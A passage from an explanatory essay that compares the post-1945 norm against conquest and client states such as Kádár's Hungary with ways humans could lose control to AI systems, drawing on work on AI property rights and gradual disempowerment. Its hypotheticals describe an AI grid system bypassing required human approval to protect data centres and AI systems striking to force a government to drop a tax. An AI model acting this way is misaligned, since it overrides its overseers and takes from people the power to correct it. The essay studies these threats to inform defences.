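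O'Mahoney uses the decline of peace treaties as a more precise test. More than 70 percent of wars between states before 1950 ended with a peace treaty, but only 15 percent did afterwards. If other governments won't honour a treaty that rewards the victor, the victor gains little from one. Treaties should therefore still be signed where they distribute no spoils or where other governments have another reason to accept them. O'Mahoney finds that all seven peace treaties signed since 1945 fit this prediction. El Salvador and Honduras agreed to send any border disagreement to the International Court of Justice. Spain held off Moroccan attacks in its north-west African territories and then, in a 1958 treaty, gave Morocco land it had already promised to hand over.

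O'Mahoney also compares two Japanese wars against China. After the war of 1894–95, China signed a treaty that gave Japan Taiwan, other territory and 200 million taels of silver. Russia, Germany and France objected to one of the territorial gains because it threatened their own plans in northern China, and Japan gave it up in exchange for 30 million more taels. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, the United States and the League of Nations announced that they would not recognise any treaty obtained by force. Japan and China signed an armistice in 1932, but no treaty that transferred territory. This is only one pair of cases, and Japan did sign a treaty with Manchukuo.

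Fazal argues instead that the declarations and treaties are missing because states avoid admitting that they are at war, so that they can evade the laws of war, which have become much more demanding. O'Mahoney points out that the tactic doesn't work. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin's arrest in March 2023, although Russia had never declared war on Ukraine. Governments may still hope it will work, so the objection weakens Fazal's explanation without refuting it. But O'Mahoney's theory can also explain why other governments refuse to recognise conquests, which the wish to evade the laws of war can't.

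The theory's breadth is also a problem, because O'Mahoney can count avoiding a conquest, making a smaller one and giving an excuse for a large one as effects of the same change. The theory would be easier to test if it predicted which excuses other governments will accept. India and Argentina both appealed to decolonisation, but knowing that India succeeded and Argentina failed does not tell us what will happen next time. The evidence from peace treaties is more convincing because a particular kind of treaty is missing, as the theory implies it should be.

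Fazal agrees with O'Mahoney that excuses matter, and writes in *Conquest Is Back* that the norm will have died when states stop invoking it or justifying their actions in its terms. In *Might Unmakes Right*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) see a similar danger in Donald Trump's threats to take territory by force. If Altman is right, such talk should matter less, and attackers will keep choosing places where they expect no war.

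### Israeli opinion on Syrian land

Israeli troops seized territory in Syria after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In an experiment reported in *Contemplating Conquest* (2026), Cavari, Efrat and Yair asked Israelis about different uses of that land to test whether ordinary people distinguish between controlling territory and taking it. Respondents were more willing to support an occupation limited to military control than civilian settlement or annexation. The researchers regard occupation as legally acceptable and the other two policies as conquest, so they interpret this result as an encouraging sign that norms constrain people.

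In a separate poll, Reichman University researchers surveyed 811 Israelis in early January 2025. Among Jewish respondents, 63 percent wanted a permanent military presence in the Syrian Golan and 32 percent wanted settlements there, according to The Jerusalem Post. Far fewer Arab citizens supported either policy in the areas the poll covered.

The gap is consistent with a norm against conquest, but Israelis could also have preferred military control for practical reasons. Settlements need protection and are harder to remove than troops, and many Israelis thought that troops in Syria would make them safer. Public opinion is only one influence on a government's decisions. If the norm did shape these answers, it seems to have discouraged taking the land more than controlling it, since most Jewish respondents were content for the army to stay permanently.

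The norm may also weaken when people see others break it. Schultz describes a study in which Chinese respondents prompted to think about Russia's invasion of Ukraine were more likely to find force against Taiwan morally justified.

### Restraint before 1945

European empires were already leaving each other's colonies alone between 1815 and 1914, though all three explanations treat the twentieth century as the turning point. European states fought 18 wars with each other in Europe during the same period, so a general reluctance to fight can't explain this restraint. Goettlich argues that European governments regarded colonial borders as lawful and saw empire as a shared project of trade and "civilisation", which a war between Europeans would damage.

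European states also had self-interested reasons not to seize each other's colonies. Small European populations ruled much larger ones and feared rebellion. When war broke out in 1914, British Kenya's only daily newspaper called for the African colonies to stay neutral, and Germany's governor in East Africa hated the idea of fighting there. The British navy also made British colonies very hard to take. In 1898 French and British expeditions met at Fashoda on the upper Nile, and France withdrew after Britain showed it was ready to fight. Goettlich treats Fashoda as evidence of restraint, but it also shows the effect of British power. The pattern holds only for European states, since the United States took several of Spain's colonies by force that same year.

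Conquest had limits inside Europe too. The great powers had accepted the partitions of Poland with resignation in the eighteenth century, but they protested against Prussia's conquests in 1864 and 1871. Goettlich notes that Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian leader, arranged for France to attack first in 1870 so that taking Alsace-Lorraine would look like the result of a defensive war. O'Mahoney associates this sort of relabelling with the twentieth century. Jurists already disagreed about whether conquest gave any right to land, and those in South America almost unanimously said it did not.

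O'Mahoney's contrast between old and new is therefore overstated, but partly right. Other governments accepted Alsace-Lorraine as German after Bismarck won his war, whereas most governments still refuse to accept Crimea as Russian. In the nineteenth century, a plausible excuse and a victory could give a state title to land. Since 1945, they have usually not been enough unless other governments accepted some further justification, as they did in Goa.

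The earlier restraint protected colonial powers but not the people they ruled. It also left European powers free to profit from a country without ruling it. In 1824 George Canning, the British foreign secretary, described newly independent Latin America as free and, unless Britain badly mismanaged its affairs, "English".

### Five acts compared

The evidence of restraint is strongest for the absorption of whole states, as we would expect from all three accounts. It is weaker for the annexation of small pieces of territory, and depends heavily on whether people live there. Some states also held back from claiming land they could have annexed. Turkey has never annexed northern Cyprus, and Russia has not formally annexed Abkhazia or South Ossetia, the two regions it took from Georgia in 2008. In these cases the norm may have affected claims to the land more than control of it.

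Rules against imposing a government have had less visible effect. Elden observed in 2005 that states were increasingly challenging the idea that each government is sovereign within its borders, especially through humanitarian intervention and after the attacks of September 2001. But they still insisted that borders should not change. More recently, IAI, an Italian foreign-policy institute, described the second Trump administration as pursuing "forceful regime change in Venezuela and Cuba".

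An unused power to intervene leaves almost no events to count. One could look for stronger states that gave up such a power, as the United States did on paper when it dropped the Platt Amendment in 1934. But Cyprus became independent in 1960 under a treaty that reserved a right for Britain, Greece and Turkey to act if its constitutional order broke down. Turkey cited that treaty when it invaded in 1974. For the 14 years in between, Cypriot governments had to reckon with a power that would not have appeared in any list of conquests or imposed governments.

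| Act | Evidence about restraint after 1945 | How strong is the evidence of restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbing a whole state | Attempts became very rare, and Tanzania left Uganda in existence after defeating it | Strong, though fear of war and the difficulty of ruling a hostile population also help to explain it |
| Annexing a piece of a state | Seizures of inhabited land fell around the 1980s, and most governments refuse to recognise annexations | Moderate for inhabited land, weak for empty land |
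| Holding a piece without annexing it | India returned land to Pakistan, but Turkey has stayed in northern Cyprus, and Israelis favoured military control over annexation | Weak |
| Imposing a government | Foreign powers did this about as often as before, though there were more governments to overthrow | Weak |
| Keeping an unused power to intervene | The United States gave up the Platt Amendment, but Turkey kept a treaty right over Cyprus, and nobody has counted such powers | Very weak |

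## Whether AI systems might protect human existence but not human control

The rule against conquest protected the existence of states better than their independence. Some writers on AI expect AI systems to respect human lives and property even after becoming much stronger than humans. If these writers are right, humans might end up in roughly the position of Hungary after 1956, with recognised rights but little say over what mattered most.

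The argument has four premises:

1. Many powerful AI systems might keep a rule that protects weak parties, because breaking it would endanger each of them.
2. Such a rule would protect what others can easily check, mainly whether people exist and what they legally own.
3. An AI system could gain control over human affairs without openly breaking the rule.
4. Humans could not make each small loss costly enough to stop the next one.

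If all four hold, humans could keep formal standing (recognised existence, legal title and official authority) but lose effective control over decisions that a stronger party opposes. This possibility doesn't show that AI systems will want control. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that even if AIs seized vast power, showing that humans had lost theirs would take a further argument.

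### Why AI systems might leave human property alone

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs that could earn wages and own things would have a reason not to rob humans. Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI developers, starts with the example of Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because everyone else would wonder whose property was next and would stop working and investing.

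In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Assadi cites what happened in Russia after the Bolsheviks confiscated most of its land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. A civil war caused some of that damage, but few economists would deny that the confiscations made it worse. An AI that owned shares or land would lose from a similar collapse. It would be in a similar position to the new African governments that kept their inherited borders because they feared losing land themselves.

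Assadi's argument does not require humans to be useful, because they may live off their investments. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to be able to own property and make contracts, but they expect peace to come from trade, with AIs hiring humans for work such as maintaining data centres.

Filan doubts that idle humans would be as safe as Alaskans, who do useful work and could put up some fight. AIs could draw an obvious distinction between owners who contribute something and owners who don't. Assadi replies that most AIs will eventually contribute nothing either. The weakest AIs will still own savings after newer models make them obsolete, so they would not want a precedent for robbing owners who do no useful work. Even AIs that could never become obsolete might depend on the labour of weaker ones and want to avoid a strike.

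A large number of AIs also makes a first breach more likely. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing some human property, and that once one does, the others have less reason to hold back. If 200 such systems act independently, the chance that at least one seizes property is about 63 percent. Assadi agrees that this is somewhat concerning, but thinks the other AIs might police the offender to protect the system they all rely on.

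Assadi's argument fails if one AI gets so far ahead of the others that it has no rival to fear. Assadi puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own software, at 5 to 10 percent, but the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) treats very fast progress as highly plausible. Assadi also expects AIs to join the economy gradually because their skills are uneven. At the start of 2026, he wrote, they could solve olympiad mathematics but struggled to book a flight. If such gaps close quickly, AIs will depend on human property law for less time. Even with property rights for AIs, Assadi estimates a 5 to 10 percent risk of something like human extinction or enslavement, and perhaps twice that without them.

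### Rules that leave humans out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, answer this kind of argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*. They think AIs could respect one another's property without respecting that of humans. If you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he was a thief who might rob you. AIs might also have ways of trusting each other that humans lack, such as inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a third AI to represent them both. *on owning galaxies* similarly argues that AIs might recognise each other's property through agreements that humans were never part of.

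European empires followed a rule of this kind when they left each other's colonies alone but kept conquering non-European peoples. Britain could watch France conquer an African kingdom without concluding that France would take Kenya next.

Assadi's best reply is that humans and AIs would start inside the same legal system. Amazon doesn't take the stall of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though he doesn't understand its corporate structure. Assadi thinks the clearest case in which total expropriation benefited the conqueror was the colonisation of Tasmania, where settlers and the Aboriginal inhabitants shared no property system. A shared register of owners would probably help humans, because an AI that wanted to cancel their titles would have to convince other owners that their own titles were different. But if those other owners were AIs, that difference might be enough to convince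 them.

The first premise may therefore be true, but it is far from established. If it is false and there is no such rule, humans could lose their lives and property as well as control.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give all the big decisions to ordinary mice, which choose by running over a board with options written on it. By law, the mice also own most of the city, and the human residents must use it for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would soon hold almost all the real power, and that the law would eventually change so that the mice no longer owned most of the property.

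The first of these predictions seems safer than the second. The humans could take control without repealing anything, by deciding which options to write on the board, where to put the food, and what the mice meant. They might keep the ceremony for generations if it took little effort. The comparison exaggerates human helplessness, since people, unlike mice, can read the options and complain about them.

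### The Indian princes

Assadi uses British India to show that stronger societies don't usually take everything from the people they conquer. Some royal houses that predated British rule, such as Hyderabad's, kept their lands until 1948. This is good evidence that property can survive conquest, but these rulers lost much of their political power.

Under treaties of 1798 and 1800, the Nizam, Hyderabad's ruler, dismissed his French-trained troops, paid for a British-controlled force and gave up independent dealings with other states. In 1853 the Nizam assigned the province of Berar to the British to cover the cost of troops. They governed Berar until 1947, although it still formally belonged to the Nizam. When a later Nizam, one of the richest men in the world, asked for it back in the 1920s, the viceroy refused and told him that no Indian ruler could claim to negotiate with Britain as an equal.

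After the revolt of 1857, Britain promised the princes that it would annex no more of their land. It largely kept that promise, but its officials advised the rulers it protected and sometimes removed them. Britain found the princes useful because they governed much of the country cheaply and had mostly stayed loyal during the revolt. Fear of losing its own territory next had little to do with its restraint, since no other power in India could threaten Britain in the same way.

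When British rule ended, the Nizam tried to make Hyderabad independent, but the Indian army took the state in September 1948 after a few days of fighting. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti expects something similar to happen to people who own shares in an AI economy but have no army or political power. A state fighting for its existence would requisition their factories and leave them with only pieces of paper. Owners can keep their property after losing control, as the Nizams did for about 150 years, but only while those in control have reasons to leave it alone.

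### What other AI systems could check

A rule that many parties enforce works best when they can all see a breach. Governments can see that an army has crossed a border or that a state has announced an annexation, but they find it much harder to tell whether a cabinet changed its policy because it was persuaded or because it was afraid. Similarly, AI systems watching each other could confirm that humans were alive and still registered as landowners, but they might find it harder to tell whether humans had agreed to a decision out of persuasion or fear.

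Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that two sides can limit a conflict more easily if each visibly has something like what the other wants to protect. Human armies can agree to spare cities because both sides have them. AIs may have no cities or civilians, so there may be no obvious limit for them and humans to agree on. Property could be an exception if AIs owned it too, which is one reason to expect a shared rule to cover legal title before anything else.

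In an essay for Forethought, a research organisation, Tom Davidson shows how hard it would be to verify a rule about control. He fears that the first country to build superintelligence, probably the United States, could dominate all the others. He proposes designing the AI so that it would never attack weaker states or interfere with their sovereignty. Those states could not rely only on inspecting how developers trained the AI, because they would also need to know that no combination of American officials and other AIs could switch it off or replace it. Davidson compares this to working out who would win a civil war. Testing whether a state is a client raises the same difficulty, because it requires knowing what would happen if the state refused its patron's demands.

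AIs might be much better than governments at such tests. If they can inspect each other's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, they could discover that one was planning to manipulate a parliament. Weaker AIs might want a rule against manipulation, since stronger ones could manipulate them too. So the second premise is less certain for AIs than it was for states.

Even when a breach is visible, someone must be willing to act on it, and no outside state sent troops to stop the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956. AIs that sold advice to humans would also have a commercial reason to keep the line between persuasion and manipulation vague.

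### A small seizure and a client government

An AI system could seize a small amount of control in much the same way that a state seizes a small piece of land. Suppose the system manages a city's electricity supply, and the utility's rules require a human engineer to approve any change to the order in which districts lose power during a shortage. One night in a heatwave, the system changes the order without asking, to keep a group of data centres running, and tells the engineers in the morning. To reverse the change, they would have to take the system offline and run the grid by hand for several days, so they leave the new order in place. The rules still require their approval for such changes.

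Nobody has died and no property has changed hands, so other AIs would see no breach of a rule that protects human existence and legal ownership. The company also never agreed to give up the decision, whereas in gradual disempowerment people lose influence because they themselves hand over work and decisions.

A client government would be a human government that keeps its offices but can't uphold a major decision if the AIs it depends on object. Suppose a group of cooperating AI systems runs a country's payments, tax collection, hospital scheduling and army supplies. Parliament prepares a heavy tax on companies that AIs own, and the systems announce that they will stop work on the day it takes effect. If AIs have the right to refuse work, as Assadi proposes, the strike is lawful. Pensions would go unpaid for months, so the government drops the bill, and later governments don't bring it back.

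The table compares this imaginary country with Hungary under János Kádár.

| Question | Hungary after 1956 | The country in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the government? | Moscow | Voters, though a strike could bring down any cabinet |
| Who commands the armed forces? | Hungarian officers, within the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact | Human officers, who depend on AIs for supplies |
| Can it leave the arrangement? | No | Yes in law, but only by going without basic services |
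| What happens when it refuses an important demand? | The invasion of 1956 had shown what to expect | The AIs stop work until it gives in |

The country in the scenario has more freedom than Hungary had. Its voters can choose a government willing to endure the strike, and a rival group of AIs might offer to replace the strikers. But the power to switch the systems off would be of little use if nobody could keep the hospitals running afterwards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this problem, and adds that a person may approve a decision without being able to judge it properly.

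The AI Futures Project's scenario has both a client organisation and a treaty that protects human existence. At a fictional Chinese company, an AI handles security, writes the training code and chooses the experiments while human managers keep their posts. Later, three AIs make a deal to divide the resources of outer space. Two of them take three-quarters and leave Earth alone, and the third holds the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Most governments know only about a public arms control treaty, not this deal, and the peace rests partly on the threat of biological weapons. The story illustrates how such an outcome might come about but isn't evidence that it would.

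Humans could lose their property without anyone breaking the law. *On owning galaxies* suggests that an advanced AI could persuade people to sign it away in a legally binding way. Assadi describes an earlier example, in which Thomas Jefferson hoped to get Native Americans to farm more intensively and exchange most of their land for tools and training, after which the United States would recognise their borders around the rest. Assadi calls this a semi-coerced sale, and thinks it was economically rational but not necessarily just. If AIs acquired human land through sales like these, their titles would be legally valid, and other owners would have little reason to worry about their own.

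### Whether humans could resist small losses

The engineers in the heatwave face much the same choice as a state that is losing territory in small pieces. Running the grid by hand for several days would be worse than accepting the loss of one decision, even if they suspect that the system will take others.

Assadi points out that weak groups often do great damage to strong ones, as insurgencies show, and that computers are easier to destroy than land. If AIs tried to take everything, humans might do them heavy damage in return. But this threat works poorly against small steps, because people don't start insurgencies over something as minor as the order of power cuts. It could also backfire, and Assadi is not at all optimistic about what would happen to humans if many of them attacked AIs.

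People would also have to act together. A company that shut down its AI systems in protest would lose customers to competitors that didn't, and a country that did so might fall behind its rivals. Davidson warns weaker states that their leverage will shrink the longer they wait, because the leading country will pull further ahead. Humans could lose leverage over AIs in the same way.

However, humans can make an unauthorised change much easier to reverse by preparing for it. The grid company could keep enough trained staff to run the network by hand and have them practise every year. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends strict limits on what systems may do, along with automated monitoring and tested response procedures. For states, Davidson suggests the harsher measure of giving America's allies the means to destroy American data centres if the United States cuts off their access to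 AI. This would work somewhat like a tripwire garrison, by making the weaker side's response more credible.

The fourth premise is therefore a prediction about how well people will prepare. Humans might secure a right to end the arrangement while they still have much to offer, as Iceland did with American troops.

### How humans differ from weak states

Humans have powers over AI systems that Hungary never had over the Soviet Union. They design the systems, own the computers that run them, and write the laws that will determine what AIs may own. This is the best reason to think the history of client states is too pessimistic a guide.

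An early advantage can disappear, though. *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares future humans to the European aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 100 to 200 years, the aristocracy had become a minor political force. Factories and railways earned much more than farmland, and most of the growth went to new firms that the old landowners didn't own. One reader objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, while another pointed to the royal houses that lost everything. If the first reader is right, the example fits the argument here well, since those families kept their wealth after losing most of their power.

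Another reader of the essay thought humans might keep most of their capital if developers learned to align AIs, meaning to make them reliably pursue the goals people intend. It would be as if the aristocrats had entered the Industrial Revolution with industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. The subjects of a patron state never had the chance to shape its motives in this way.

AIs that cared about humans might still not leave them in charge. Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, argues that a very slight concern for human welfare could be enough to keep humanity alive and comfortable, because a superintelligence would have to give up almost nothing to do this. It would have to give up far more to share control of the future, so preserving human control would take either much more concern or a specific commitment to let people decide.

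Scott Alexander, replying to *On owning galaxies*, thinks AIs may be committed to obeying the law and deferring to a human board. AI companies already write specifications for how their models should behave, and these could continue to include such instructions. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander also considers superintelligences that rule "like benevolent gods", but he doubts that companies would build them, since a company would prefer an AI that listens to it. If he is right, some humans would keep control, though perhaps only a few.

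Patrons have needed local people in ways that AIs may not. Assadi notes that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility because this made Mexico easier to run. In 1968 the Soviet Union needed the signatures of the Czechoslovak leaders it had arrested. An AI that could do all the work itself would have no such need. Human officials would then have less power to refuse, and the AI would have less reason to keep them in office.

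But AI systems that have no use for people may also have less reason to exploit them. Nesov observes that factory-farmed animals suffer because they are useful, whereas a mature superintelligence would have nothing to extract from humans. Salib and Goldstein's proposal instead relies on the possibility that AIs will want human labour, which people could then withhold.

States are alike in that they have territories and populations, and each can imagine being in another's place. AIs, unlike humans, can copy themselves and may become much more capable within months. Goldstein argues that such shifts in power make bargains hard to trust, because a stronger AI could demand new terms. Both differences make it less likely that AIs would keep a rule protecting humans at all. Goldstein suggests limiting increases in AI capabilities and giving AIs physical territory, so that the two sides would have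 more in common.

### Living well without control

Some people would accept the loss of control if they were safe and comfortable. Davidson thinks the citizens of countries that fell far behind the United States could still be free and very rich by today's standards, as long as the US AI refused to interfere with them. Nesov expects that humanity's quality of life would have few limits if AIs permanently disempowered it. One reader of the essay on capital went further, arguing that peaceful disempowerment need not be bad if AIs deserve a share of the future, as our children do. Another objected that the same change of values would make it desirable for the first reader to give him all their possessions.

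Most people already have little control over their governments, and many of them live well. A person with a secure income, good medicine and time for friends might reasonably care little who sets industrial policy. Control also brings burdens, and humans have often used it badly. For someone who judges the future mainly by how people's lives go, a generous and stable AI government could easily be better than many human ones.

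Philip Pettit's account of domination leads to a different answer, and *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the same tradition to AI. On this view, people who lived well under AIs that could overrule them at any time would still be unfree, however kind the AIs were.

Losing control is also a more practical worry for those who don't share Pettit's idea of freedom, because people without control can't correct a mistake or respond if the AIs' goals change. A reader of Nesov's essay called the arrangement fragile, since AIs that valued humans slightly less might let them die out, while AIs that valued them slightly more might share power. Nesov too regards permanent disempowerment as a great loss, because humanity would receive only a tiny part of the resources of about four billion reachable galaxies. Many people would not care about losing those resources, but they might still want to be able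 to change their minds.

Hungary is a small test of whether comfort is enough to make people accept losing control. Many Hungarians seem to have put up with Kádár's government because of relatively high living standards. But at the first free election in more than forty years, they voted his party's successors out of power. The economy was in trouble by then, so the vote was partly a judgement on living standards, but Hungarians also had no chance to vote the party out earlier.

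## How humans could lose control through gradual delegation

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it, making a threat or breaking a rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how human influence could fade through many separate decisions to let AI do work that people used to do. This doesn't require a patron or a plan. A company replaces its accountants because software is cheaper, and a ministry lets an AI system draft regulations because the drafts are better. Each decision may be sensible, but people could still end up with much less say over what companies and ministries do.

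### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why governments and markets serve human interests as well as they do. People tell these institutions what they want by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also can't function without people, and the authors think this dependence may matter even more than elections.

States have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that governments had to give something in return. A state that wanted a skilled workforce had reason to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had reason to extend political rights. Government is also much cheaper when most people obey the law without being forced to. Even a dictator needs police officers, who come from the population they control and sometimes refuse orders.

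Markets depend on people in a similar way. By the paper's figures, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the American economy, and pay for work was about 60 percent of national output for over a century. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because employers need their work.

If AI could do nearly all of this work more cheaply, governments could tax AI companies instead of wages, and automated surveillance and weapons could replace people who might refuse an order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from people's wages and spending, and that a general strike halves that portion. The government loses 40 percent of its revenue and will probably negotiate. If wages and spending later supply only 10 percent of revenue, the same strike costs the government 5 percent, and machines may do the strikers'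 jobs in the meantime. People still have the right to strike, but striking no longer puts much pressure on the government.

Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would still pass laws, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. Oversight boards would still meet, though they might need more AI to understand what they were overseeing.

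Competition makes it hard to limit delegation to AI. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than its rivals, and governments face the same pressure from other states. People also have less reason to learn a skill once they expect machines to take it over, so they start to lose the ability to do the work themselves before that happens. Fixing one problem can also weaken people's position in another way. A government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income protects living standards, but it leaves citizens relying for money on a government that no longer depends on them.

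Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little influence over where the economy or the state is going. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment requires much more to go wrong, because a rich society could feed everyone at little cost if anyone with power wanted it to.

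### States that live on oil

Some governments already depend much less on their citizens because they live largely on outside income, such as oil revenue. Political scientists call these rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues use these states to show what can happen when a government needs its people less. Citizens who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and leading families loyal.

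Kuwait fits the pattern fairly well. Its citizens pay no income tax, most employed citizens work for the state, and in May 2024 the emir suspended the elected parliament for up to four years. Kuwaitis remain rich by world standards, so their disempowerment is closer to relative than absolute.

Norway is an exception to this pattern. It was already a well-established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. This is encouraging for countries that are democracies before AI takes over most of their work, though Norway kept taxing its people heavily and still needed them to work. Political scientists disagree about whether oil wealth generally hinders democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that it does, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a longer period, found in 2011 that it does not.

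Even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, clerks and engineers, so AI could reduce a government's need for people much further than oil has. Somebody always controls the oil money, though. Oil has strengthened some kings and presidents at everyone else's expense, but people have remained in charge of every oil state.

### Whether the owners of AI would keep their power

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay on protecting weaker states from a superintelligence, makes a similar point about AI in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that governments would have less reason to care about citizens whose work they didn't need. But he expects a small group of owners, executives and officials to end up with enormous power, while Kulveit and colleagues think everyone could lose power.

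Davidson argues that people would stop earning wages, but some would still own shares and other property, and AI could invest on their behalf. If AIs earned their own money, governments could tax more than half of it and give the proceeds to people. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If they had truthful AI systems that did what they asked, those systems would warn them that they were about to lose power, and a group that small could probably agree on a way to prevent it. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than power becoming extremely concentrated or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

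Even if Davidson is right, most people would lose control. Someone with no public office and few shares might have as little effective control under a hundred human rulers as under AI systems. His argument therefore matters more for who ends up in charge than for whether ordinary people keep their influence.

Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI may be good. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-aligned AI could be better in all these respects. Davidson compares leaving big decisions to humans in the future to leaving them to a ten-year-old. Handing decisions to AI might even increase our control over events by making us more likely to get what we choose.

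People already accept this kind of bargain when they let a surgeon operate on them. It works best when they can tell afterwards whether the decision was good, and can go to someone else next time. If people can no longer judge an AI system's decisions or replace it, they won't find out whether it was less well aligned than they thought. Davidson expects a gradual process to give people time to learn and respond, with AI's help. After ten years, people probably would understand the problem better, but they might also have less power to address it.

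In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit asks why people with formal power would keep real power. He expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution, but not necessarily the person who nominally runs it. If the US government's systems served the government as a whole, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If they served the president personally, the country would be moving towards dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. Davidson answers that leaders would foresee this and change the systems' goals. He also asks why AI loyal to a state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

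Another participant in the discussion thinks leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, being rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it pleases. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others to do the same, because they can't have power later if they lose it in the short term. This is a plausible reason for a small group to fail to cooperate, although many rulers care a great deal about what happens after them.

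Davidson is more convincing about a president or chief executive who has clear aims and decides how the AI is trained, while Kulveit is more convincing about large organisations where no one person sets the goals. Most governments work in this second way, which is partly why their citizens are free.

### The British monarchy

Kulveit gives the British monarchy as an example of formal power that has lost its substance. The British state still does many things in the king's name. The predecessors of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs began collecting customs duties in about the thirteenth century, and the king then had a large say in the duties and could spend the money, but Charles III has neither power.

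A commenter replied that kings didn't lose their powers quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded in 1649, James II lost his throne in 1688, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI in 1793. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers because they had seen what happened to kings who refused. If so, the equivalent for AI would be that AI systems take over some countries violently and others then surrender peacefully.

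The commenter is right that the decisive losses came through force. After James fled, the Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the monarch from suspending laws, raising taxes or keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. But much of the later decline involved no direct force. Queen Anne refused to approve a bill in 1708, and no monarch has refused one since. William IV replaced Lord Melbourne's government in 1834, but the new ministry could not win a majority in the House of Commons, and William had to take Melbourne back within months. The king could not govern without the Commons, so nobody needed to threaten his life. Still, the revolutions were well within memory, so it is hard to say how much the monarchs gave up from habit and how much from fear.

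The British monarchy therefore shows that an office can lose its power while keeping its name and ceremonies, as gradual disempowerment requires. But it is poor evidence that this can happen without initial violence. Its power also passed to people who wanted it and were ready to fight for it, while the AI systems in Kulveit's account need not want power. Without a rival, people may never see a moment to resist.

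The same history better supports Kulveit's claim that rulers listen to people they need. Charles I governed for eleven years without Parliament by collecting money it had not granted him. He recalled it in 1640 because a war with the Scots cost more than he could raise on his own. If he had had a large income that did not depend on his subjects, such as oil revenue, he might never have recalled it.

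Persuasion may also have mattered. According to one comment, most of the best writers in the eighteenth century were commoners, and some kings and nobles sincerely came to agree with them. AI that wrote most of what people read might similarly persuade them to give up power. The commenter doubts this would be decisive. Even if groups that favoured human control paid for only 1 percent of the AIs doing this writing, what those AIs wrote might be about as engaging as the rest, and people might prefer it.

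### When delegation becomes disempowerment

Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a way to tell when delegation has gone too far. Humanity is permanently disempowered if it has lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of regaining it. Delegation by itself meets neither condition. People who hand over a task may still have the right to decide, other ways to get the task done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They don't have to supervise every action, but they must be able to challenge decisions and revise the objectives.

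The table combines the two conditions, with illustrative examples.

| | Realistic means of restoring control exist | They are gone |
|---|---|---|
| **People still decide what matters** | A hospital uses AI to schedule operations and could go back to doing it by hand | Managers still set the hospital's priorities, but nobody could run it without the AI |
| **People no longer decide** | Hungary between 1956 and 1989 | Permanent disempowerment |

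The hardest problem to notice is dependence, as when a hospital can't run without its AI system. The managers get what they ask for, so nothing seems wrong, but they would have no good response if the system began to serve them badly.

The criterion is demanding, because a loss of control that lasted for decades would not meet it if people eventually regained control. Many Hungarians spent their whole working lives under a government they couldn't replace. The criterion is also hard to apply while the loss is still going on. In 1970 nobody in Budapest could have known that Soviet policy would change within twenty years, and a careful observer might well have concluded that Hungarians had no realistic way to regain control.

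Humans could use their own skills to take back control from AI systems, but those skills may fade quickly. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI aid for spotting precancerous growths in the bowel. Before the aid arrived, doctors found at least one such growth in 28 percent of colonoscopies. In the months afterwards, they found at least one in 22 percent of the colonoscopies they did without the aid. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Doctors can also practise again, if someone notices the decline and pays for the training.

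### Personal decisions handed to a chatbot

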